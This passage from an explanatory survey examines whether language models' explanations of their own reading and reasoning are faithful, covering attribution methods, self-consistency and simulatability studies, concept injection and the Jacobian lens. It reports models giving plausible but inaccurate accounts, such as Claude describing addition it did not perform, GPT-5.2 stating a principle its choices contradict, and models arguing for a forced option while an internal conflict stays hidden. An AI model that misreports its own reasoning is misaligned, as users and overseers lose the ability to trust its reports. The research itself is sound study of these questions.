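| Shapley shares | Ordinary chat, or the model's probabilities | Every combination of cues, each with repeated runs if probabilities are hidden | How much of the joint effect to credit to each cue | Confusing cues that can replace each other with cues that are all necessary |
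| ContextCite | The probability of a given reply | About 32 runs, which can take place in parallel | Which sentences made that wording more likely | Duplicated information, dependence on earlier parts of the reply |
| Attention weights | Internal states | One run | Which positions a head copied from | Treating the weight as a measure of importance |
| Activation patching | Reading and changing internal states | A few runs for one state, many more to search the whole model | The answer depends on that state | Backup paths, assuming that the state contains the answer itself |
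| Attribution graphs | Internal states and a trained transcoder | Expensive training, then hours of human interpretation | Possible steps from prompt to answer, which interventions can confirm | Large error terms, fixed attention, wrongly labelled features |
| Feature pairs in attention scores | Internal states and trained sparse autoencoders | Similar to attribution graphs | Why a head gave a word a high score | Overlooking other words' scores, heads that compensate for each other |

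## How accurate a chatbot's account of its own reading is

Most users who want to know why a chatbot took "bank" to mean a riverbank will ask it rather than delete words and run dozens of trials. Suppose the chatbot in the fishing chat has answered "Fetch the net", and the user writes, "What did you think 'bank' meant, and how did you know?" It might reply, "I took it to mean the riverbank, because you said that Ana and Tom went fishing."

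When a user asks a chatbot to explain how it read a message, the model runs again on the transcript, which now includes its earlier answer and the new question. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) describes generating an explanation as "simply another execution of the language model". The model has no log of its earlier decisions to consult when it writes the explanation.

The chatbot's explanation could come from rereading the transcript. Anyone who saw "fishing" a few lines above "bank" could give the same reason without knowing anything about this model. The explanation could also come from general beliefs, learned from its training text, about how people or language models interpret ambiguous words. Or it could come from traces of the original computation, since the vectors at the user's earlier words have not changed and attention heads can still copy information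 from them. It takes separate experiments to establish whether models use these traces, and so have privileged access to their own workings.

All three sources could produce the same sentence about fishing. The chatbot may even be explaining a decision that didn't affect its answer, since it would have answered "Fetch the net" whichever way it interpreted "bank".

### Convincing or faithful

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing and logical it seems to people. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but judging faithfulness takes evidence about the model.

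Suppose the chatbot chose the net only because nets are more closely associated with fishing than buckets are. The explanation "Ana took the net, and 'she' must be Ana" would then be plausible but not faithful. The faithful explanation would sound like a poor reason, and the user might trust the chatbot less for giving it.

An explanation can also be partly faithful. For example, "You said that Ana and Tom went fishing" would mention a real cue but leave out "net" and "bucket", which could have led to the same reading without it.

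### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the computation with attribution graphs and found that the model had used a different method.

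The model had followed two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other calculated only the exact last digit, by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. The model produced the token "95" before it was asked about its method, so that question can't have affected the answer.

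The explanation correctly included 6 + 9, but the graph showed no carrying. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal volume in a list of references. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998, which is causal evidence for the last-digit path.

A carrying step might still be hidden in the part of the computation that the graph doesn't explain. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of the mechanism. But other work also suggests that models don't add the way schoolchildren do. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by moving around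 the helix, rather like the hand of a clock.

The mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which describe the schoolbook method, but learns to add through changes to its weights that make its answers more accurate. Those changes don't have to produce a method that matches the explanation.

The same could happen with a pronoun. A person who answered "the net" would explain that "she" is Ana and that Ana took the net. A model would probably give the same explanation even if it had found the answer through the order of the pairs, using the positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified.

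### Checking an explanation in a new chat

Researchers without access to a model's internal states can still check whether its explanation agrees with what it does next. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call this a self-consistency check. In their example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job. The user asks for an edit of five words or fewer that would make it accept the candidate, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The user then submits the edited résumé in a new chat, since in the old one the model might accept it only because the user had just asked for an edit that would lead to acceptance. In the new chat, the model accepts the candidate.

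They tested three kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation, as in the résumé example, changes the text to get a different answer. A feature attribution lists the words the model needs to answer, and a redaction blanks those words out. The last two pass if the model answers "unknown" once the words are gone.

The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model gave reliable counterfactuals only for film reviews, and reliable lists of important words only for two other tasks. For film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful kind of explanation from Llama 2, lists of words from Mistral, and redactions from Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general, though the models they tested are now several generations old.

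Two of the four tasks, bAbI and MCTest, involve answering questions about a short passage, so they test explanations of reading in context. In the fishing chat, the chatbot might list "fishing" as the word it needed to interpret "bank". The user could blank out "fishing" in a new chat and ask which kind of bank the message meant. If the chatbot still answered "a riverbank" because of the net and bucket, its list would fail the test.

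*Mind the Gap* (2025) applied similar checks to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' reasoning. Asking for counterfactuals helped, though according to an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), each counterfactual needs its own check.

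A counterfactual can pass the check and still explain very little. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), found that models usually produced edits that changed the answer, but the edits were often much larger than necessary. Turning the fishing trip into a meeting with a mortgage adviser would change the meaning of "bank", but it wouldn't show which word had mattered. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models faced a trade-off between keeping the edit small and changing the answer.

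Larger models do better at explaining their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often its edits to a text changed its own answer. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people considered important.

That overlap makes the result harder to interpret. A model could pass by accurately reporting how it reaches its answers, but Madsen and colleagues point out that it could also pass by imitating people well enough, both when it answers and when it explains. For similar reasons, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings.

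Other tests insert a word that changes the answer and check whether the chatbot's explanation mentions it. Long explanations have an advantage in these tests, because an explanation that mentioned every word in the chat would always include the inserted one. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* examined the trade-off between brevity and completeness in 75 models, and how far models could game the scores.

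### Comparing explanations with internal states

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, tested explanations against the model's internal states. Their method extracts the concepts that an explanation presents as important, then uses an interpretability tool to test each one inside the model. The score is the share of concepts that pass:

faithfulness = concepts that pass the internal test / all concepts in the explanation

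They first tried it on questions that take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The model can recall the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country, Sweden. If the model's explanation mentions Bergman, the researchers use a tool that translates vectors into words to look for him in the vectors at and around the film's title. The table shows the results for questions that the models answered correctly.

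| Model | Explanation gave the right intermediate step | Right step found in internal states | Step in the explanation found in internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

All four models gave the right intermediate step in their explanations more often than the tool found it in their internal states. They may sometimes have gone straight from *Persona* to Sweden and worked out the director only when asked to explain. But the tool could also have missed the director. As with a probe, finding a concept doesn't show that the model used it. The models got only 7% to 22% of the questions right, so the table describes a minority of their answers.

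For classification, Bhan and colleagues used a stronger test. They removed a concept's direction from the vectors and measured whether the model became less confident in its answer. On correctly classified news articles, the share of concepts that mattered was 54.6% for the smallest Gemma model, 96.0% for the middle one and 74.0% for the largest. On legal texts, the share was 94.8% for Mistral and between 53% and 59% for the Gemma models. Classifying a news article requires reading a supplied text, but only to identify its topic. The two-step questions test what a model recalls from training.

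The researchers also found a direction in the vectors that partly distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Adding it while the Gemma models wrote their explanations made about 9% to 11% of the unfaithful ones faithful, by the same measure.

### Using explanations to predict answers

If an explanation reveals what a model bases its answers on, it should help someone predict how the model will answer a similar question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a version that measures how much better an observer predicts the model's answers with the explanation than without it.

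In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its prediction. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer. It then has to guess what the first model will say about another patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is:

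NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. This was a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG was 34.7%. Explanations that allowed perfect prediction would score 100%, ones that made no difference 0%, and ones that made predictions worse below zero.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors. Six datasets contained records about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers. For these, the similar questions came from other real records, which avoided impossible combinations such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

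Explanations helped for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It rose with model size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%.

For the proprietary models, explanations were more useful when the model reported high confidence than when it reported medium confidence, even though confidence was a poor guide to whether answers were correct. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, even always predicting the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

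The order of the answer and explanation was random, so in some runs the explanation came first and could have influenced the answer, unlike in the fishing chat.

### Explanations written by other models

The explanations helped partly by correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, the predictors often predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer when it didn't. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 18.2% with the explanation. Almost any sensible explanation might reduce this error, whether or not it described the model's reasoning.

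Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Explanation from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

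A model's own explanation was better than an outside model's in every family, too consistently to be chance. The researchers attribute the differences to privileged access. But the outside explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, so a model could supply most of the useful information from the question and answer alone, much as a stranger could explain "bank" from the transcript.

### Explanations that mislead

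After seeing the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. The two smallest models had the highest rates, while the rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. But they counted these cases whether or not the predictors were right without the explanation, so some may just have been hard to predict.

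In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle should have led it to continue both times.

The moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made predictions worse. But the researchers found little sign that models were generally hiding prejudice. When models predicted income, for instance, their explanations were no more likely to mislead if the two people differed in race, sex or age.

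### A useful explanation can describe the wrong process

Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one would let anyone predict its answer to 36 + 58. Claude actually combines two parallel paths, but both methods give 94. The explanation would not raise NSG, because a predictor that can add would get 94 without it. The explanation would fail only if someone used it to predict what happens inside the model, such as the effect of suppressing the approximate path.

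Similarly, the rule "Older patients with chest pain are at higher risk" might predict most of a model's answers even if the model never applies it and reaches its answers through hundreds of small associations. A complete and faithful explanation should make a model predictable, but so can one that misdescribes how the model works. The positive results on prediction therefore don't contradict the negative results on whether explanations describe the model's process.

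A true explanation can also lead to a wrong prediction. If the chatbot truthfully says it took "bank" to mean a riverbank because the user mentioned fishing, the user may wrongly expect that it would have interpreted "bank" differently if fishing hadn't been mentioned.

The studies also set different standards. Madsen and colleagues considered it a significant problem if even one way of phrasing the request led to unfaithful explanations. NSG is an average over thousands of cases, so a model can score well even if many of its explanations are wrong.

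### Explaining how it read a text

The records in the main NSG experiment are lists of facts about one person, with no pronouns to resolve and no earlier turns to remember. In a smaller experiment, Mayne and colleagues used questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, that are closer to the fishing chat. In one example, a professor was making mistakes in some paperwork and a truck driver was asking for advice on raising funds, and the model has to say who is incompetent. It has to connect each person with what they did, and "Can't answer" is one of the options.

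On 2,013 pairs of these questions, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. Models may be worse at explaining how they read a text, but the scores could also be lower because the questions concerned stereotypes or because a language model generated the altered versions. The low scores on moral dilemmas suggest that the subject matter may be part of the reason.

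An accurate explanation would also be valuable when a chatbot makes a mistake. In one case, a Gemma model repeatedly misread the range of a simple function, and the error nearly disappeared when researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their behaviour, found in more natural settings, helped five other models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effect of such changes. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help. After these two models were trained to explain their behaviour, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

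*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a design in which the context stays the same and only the question changes, which would suit the fishing chat. The predictor would see the chat, the answer "Fetch the net" and the chatbot's explanation, then predict the chatbot's answer to "Where should I look for it?" An explanation that mentioned the riverbank should help the predictor, whether the chatbot had settled on that meaning when it first read "bank" or only when the user asked about it.

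## Whether the account comes from the model's internal state

A chatbot might say that it took "bank" to mean a riverbank "because you said that Ana and Tom went fishing." Anyone who read the transcript could give the same reason. To learn whether such an account draws on the model's internal state, researchers look for cases where the transcript alone isn't enough to produce an accurate one. A model has privileged access to itself if it can describe itself more accurately than an outside observer with the same text could.

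Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, put this as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. If two models get the same training in explaining a model M, and one of the two is M, then M should do better:

advantage = accuracy of M explaining M − accuracy of another model explaining M

If a chatbot predicts its own behavior no better than an outside model of similar ability does, that would count against the hypothesis that its account comes from its internal state. In the fishing chat, both models could predict whether the chatbot's answer to "Where should I look for it?" would change if the user had never mentioned fishing. Deleting the mention and asking again would show whether each prediction was right. If the outside model did just as well, the chatbot's account would contain nothing that a careful reader couldn't supply.

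A positive result is harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a report that comes from a representation about the model's other representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. The rule could detect tampering reliably, and its output would depend on the internal state, but it would not be monitoring that state. For a user who asks how the model interpreted "bank", privileged access alone is mostly enough, because an account that depended on the right internal states would be useful however the model produced it.

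### Predicting its own behaviour

The simplest report a model can give about itself is a prediction of what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model did. But models struggled to predict behaviour that involved long outputs, such as writing a story, and the training did not help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model.

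As Singh and colleagues point out, a model could get this advantage by simulating itself. When asked how it would answer a question, it can work out the answer and report a property of it. Another model has different weights, so its simulation is less accurate. This is a real form of privileged access, but it involves doing the task again. A chatbot could correctly predict how it would read "bank" in a new message without retaining any trace of how it read the word last time.

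*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to separate real self-modelling from inference that an outsider could make. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, even without being trained for it. However, doing well on one task didn't guarantee doing well on another.

Another experiment bears more directly on which cue mattered. Plunkett and others (2025), as described by Singh and colleagues, trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the factors in a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately. Since the weights were random, nobody could have guessed them from the text or from common sense. But the models may have learned the weights in training as facts about themselves, much as they learn that Paris is in France, and recalled them later. No one trains a chatbot to give "fishing" a certain weight when it reads "bank",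 so it would have no such fact to recall.

### When the input gives the answer away

Some researchers have tried to test access to internal states more directly, by asking models to predict labels computed from their own vectors. In a 2025 study, Ji-An and others trained a probe on a model's vectors for sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and sorted the probe's outputs into two groups. They then showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did well, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

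Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was labelling the sentences by their meaning. The probe had learned to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct, so a model could guess a sentence's group by judging the conduct it described. To test this, they shuffled the labels at random before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's vectors, and a model with access to those vectors could in principle have predicted the groups, but the groups no longer reflected the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell to roughly what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

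That is a demanding control, because a model might have access to its meaningful states but not to an arbitrary direction. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a different test on another version of the task, where the labels came from the directions along which the vectors varied most. They trained linear classifiers on only the average of the starting vectors, which contain no context, and the classifiers matched or beat the model.

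Singh and colleagues applied the same idea to a study of context-memory conflicts by Steinmetz Yalon and others (2026). In that study, models had to predict how strongly their internal states favoured the answer they had learned, such as Paris, or the false one in the text, such as Rome. The strengths fell into three classes. Singh and colleagues' classifier received only the starting vectors of the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome").

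| Predictor | Llama 3 70B: learned answer, false answer | Gemma 3 27B: learned answer, false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46%, 54% | 48%, 42% |
| Classifier given two words | 50%, 55% | 57%, 50% |

The classifier never saw the sentence that created the conflict. Singh and colleagues suggest that it relied on a simple feature, such as how common the names are. The comparison was not quite even, since the model learned from 30 examples in its context while the classifier could draw its training examples from half of a set of 900. A matching score also doesn't prove that the model used only the input. But evidence of privileged access would have to include a result that the input can't explain, and these experiments don't provide one.

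### Planting a concept

Researchers can get around this problem by changing the model's internal state while leaving the text alone. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, using a method called concept injection. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that "thoughts" can be injected into its "mind" and that only some trials include an injection, then asks whether it detects one. On the injection trials, the researcher adds a vector for a concept to the model's activations. According to Singh and colleagues, Claude models detected injections with nontrivial accuracy. The experiment also requires few false alarms on the trials without an injection, because a model that always claimed to detect one would be right on every injection trial.

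The text is the same with and without the injection, so success does require access to internal states. Singh and colleagues question what the model detects, because in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept by telling it that it was obsessed with that concept.

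They couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, so they tested open models instead. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern, and Llama did considerably better than Claude had. But both models also frequently reported an injection in the gaslight trials.

That mistake is understandable, since the prompt had put a concept into the model's states and the available answers included no other way to report it. The next test added a third answer, "the text manipulated me". Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers, also failed with three. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in any condition.

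Singh and colleagues' result means that a correct "yes" doesn't establish that a model is aware of an injection in particular. They don't conclude that these models lack introspection, since a system could monitor the content of its states without being aware of where that content came from. They also cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models detect an anomaly but can't identify the injected concept. This would be the more serious weakness for a user, because a chatbot that could tell only that something odd had happened at "bank" could not say which meaning it had given the word.

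### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, partly to find out whether models can name the content of their states. They present it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J-lens replaces the layers after the one it reads with an estimate of their average effect, whereas the logit lens skips those layers.

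Take the vector h at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to it will alter the last layer's vector at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and the researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into logits, and norm is the usual rescaling step applied first. The result is a ranking of all the tokens in the vocabulary. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

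The lens is meant to find words that the model is ready to use if the occasion arises, and it does this mainly by averaging across prompts. Suppose that a small change to a vector raises the logit of "river" by 0.4 in one prompt, by 0.2 in another and not at all in a third (invented numbers). The average of 0.2 measures how much that change disposes the model to write "river" in general, whether or not the word is about to appear in this conversation.

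Each token has its own direction at each layer, and the researchers define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space is a small part of the model's state and never explained more than 10% of the variation in the state's vectors. Its contents make sense only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, where the lens starts to show the next token.

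To test whether reports depend on the J-space, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" component with an equally strong one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split each concept's full vector into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The part inside contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside.

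They also repeated the injection test, adding the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message. The model named the injected concept in more than half of trials, and only at the point in its reply where it was reporting on its thoughts. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best spread J-space content between positions cut the reporting rate from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not lower it.

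This is better evidence of access to content than a bare "yes", because a general sense of oddness wouldn't let the model distinguish lightning from elephants. But the result is partly built into the method. The researchers chose directions that promote particular words, so it isn't surprising that adding one makes its word more likely when the model has to fill in what it noticed. The experiment shows that an internal state can cause a report, but it doesn't show that the model represents being in that state, as the stronger condition in Singh and colleagues' argument requires.

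### Information the model uses without reporting it

The comparison between reports and other tasks is more useful for judging a chatbot's account of how it interpreted a message. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish that never named the language, followed by different tasks. While the model processed each task, they swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

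| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every kind of task, but only some of the answers depended on it. So the model must also represent the language somewhere else, in a form that is good enough for writing Spanish but doesn't determine its answer when asked which language a passage is in.

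In another experiment, the number of characters in a line entered the J-space only when the researchers asked for it. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at a fixed width, which requires tracking that count. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Shifting the counts in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

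The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing its ten strongest directions at every position across a range of layers. They spared words that the model was about to write, so that the suppression would not simply stop it from writing them. Claude could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify their sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and pick out answers from a supplied text at or near its normal level. Its accuracy on two-step factual questions dropped close to zero when the suppression covered the widest range of layers. Its performance at summarising, translating and completing analogies fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps.

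Much of the model's reading therefore continues when the part of its internal state that supports reports is largely gone. The paper calls this processing "automatic", but it doesn't yet offer a way to predict which tasks will be automatic.

### Reactions while reading

The J-space contains more than the user's words. In one message, a user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. When the dose was 1,000 mg, the lens showed "safe" and "maximum" at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. When it was 8,000 mg, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, which has no chatbot training, the lens showed only words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

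Messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing gave a similar result. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both models while they replied, but in the trained model they were already near the top while it was reading. The test included only nine such messages, but other kinds of message showed the same pattern. So an assistant can react to a message while reading it, before there is any reply to explain. If Ana and Tom had gone fishing in a thunderstorm, concern for their safety might be present at the word "fishing" without affecting "Fetch the net".

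Some of a model's internal reactions don't appear in its reply. The researchers made Claude begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, for example on whether to put animal welfare above cheap food. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option it had been made to choose, so the argument didn't show the conflict.

Another experiment bears on when a model settles on one reading of a word. The researchers blended the starting vectors of two country names and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the vector at that position reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to hold meaningful content, the vector was close to that of one country or the other. This suggests that a model tends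 to settle on one reading by the depth at which it could report it. "Bank" may behave differently, because its two senses share one starting vector and the model has to use earlier words to separate them.

### Can a model report how it linked "she" to Ana?

A chatbot may be unable to report much of how it links words to their context. Models could still judge grammar and find answers in a text when the J-space was suppressed, and finding an answer often means working out who a pronoun refers to. Bogdan and Lindsey's findings about slots also suggest this limit. A model keeps information about the previous character in a form that a probe can read, but it doesn't use that form to answer a direct question about the character's traits. The Anthropic researchers themselves draw the parallel between the slots and the J-space.

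However, none of their experiments tested pronouns, and the lens is poorly suited to testing them because it lists concepts without showing how they are related. A readout of "Ana", "net", "Tom" and "bucket" would look the same whether Ana or Tom took the net, so the lens could miss a binding that the model can report. It also covers only concepts named by a single token. The researchers add that some readouts make no sense to them, and that the early layers may appear empty because of a fault in the lens. Suppressing the concepts the lens can detect may therefore leave other reportable content in place.

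The conclusion is also too broad, because it confuses an interpretation with the process that produced it. If the user asks who "she" is, a chatbot will say Ana, and that answer can draw on the same internal link that led to the net. The chatbot may be less able to explain how the link formed, because order labels, competing attention heads and half-cancelled alternatives have no everyday names, and a model that learned to explain itself from human writing has seen few descriptions of them.

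The model's account is harder to trust when the user asks for it afterwards. In one lens experiment, researchers put one of two questions before the same passage. When Claude was asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, as the grammar required, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at several positions in the passage. In the fishing chat, the user asks about "bank" after the message, when the vectors at the earlier words can no longer change. If those vectors don't already hold a description of the cue, the model has to put one together while it processes the question, either from what they do hold or by interpreting the text again. The experiments don't show which it does.

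### Training a model to explain itself

If models don't naturally put these processes into words, training might teach them to. Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of interpretability experiments, which tested what a feature inside the model responds to, what happens after an activation patch, and how the answer changes if part of the input is missing. They trained a copy of the model and left the original unchanged, so "self-explanation" here means that the copy explains the original.

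For each feature, the researchers fed its direction in Llama-3.1-8B into the explainer as if it were a word, and the explainer had to describe the text that activates the feature. The table gives another language model's scores for descriptions of features that the explainer had not seen in training. The last column measures how well descriptions of whole activation vectors predicted where those vectors' directions would be active. All scores are out of 100.

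| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, vectors aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The model described its own features better than the larger Llama and the unrelated Qwen did, as the hypothesis predicts, but its close relatives did about as well. An explainer seems to benefit from storing information in a format similar to that of the model it describes, as these siblings do. Li and colleagues say much the same, and the gain from aligning the 70B model's vectors supports this. An advantage that a sibling model shares is hardly privileged in the ordinary sense, but it is still useful. With 0.8%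 of the training features, Llama already reached 71% of its final score on these descriptions, compared with 35% for Qwen.

For activation patching, the target was Qwen3-8B and the outsider was Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts were about simple facts, such as which country has Paris as its capital. After training, Qwen predicted the exact outcome of a patch in 64.0% of cases and Llama in 54.1%. Without training, Qwen did so in 5.0%.

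### Which part of the input mattered

The ablation results are the most relevant to the fishing chat because they concern the effect of particular words. Li and colleagues added a hint, such as "Hint: A", to the end of multiple-choice questions, and the hint was often wrong. They asked whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. They chose the cases so that the hint changed the answer in about half.

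| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Whole explanation correct | Whether the answer changes (F1 score) | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |

The F1 score penalises both missed changes and false alarms, averaged over the "changed" and "unchanged" cases, so an explainer can't score well by always giving the same verdict. The untrained model nearly did that, predicting a change only 8.6% of the time. Its prediction was right in 96.4% of cases where the hint made no difference, but in only 10.3% of cases where the hint had changed its answer. A user who asked this model whether the hint had influenced it would usually have been told no, and that answer would have been wrong about half the time.

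Training fixed most of this, and Qwen learned to explain itself far better than Llama learned to explain it. Qwen led by 25 points on whole explanations and by 10 on activation patching. Even so, Qwen may not have been reading its own state. The explainer could see the question, so it could answer it while ignoring the hint, then compare the two answers. This would work better for Qwen because a copy of Qwen tends to get the same questions wrong, while Llama tends to get different ones wrong. The result would then be another case of self-simulation, like Binder and colleagues' predictions. The prediction would be equally good for the user, but it wouldn't be a memory of what happened.

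### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so explanations that were true of it at the start could be false by the end. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens then. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own original behaviour, in the form "the answer would change to B without the hint", and added a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour:

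loss = −log P(explanation) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

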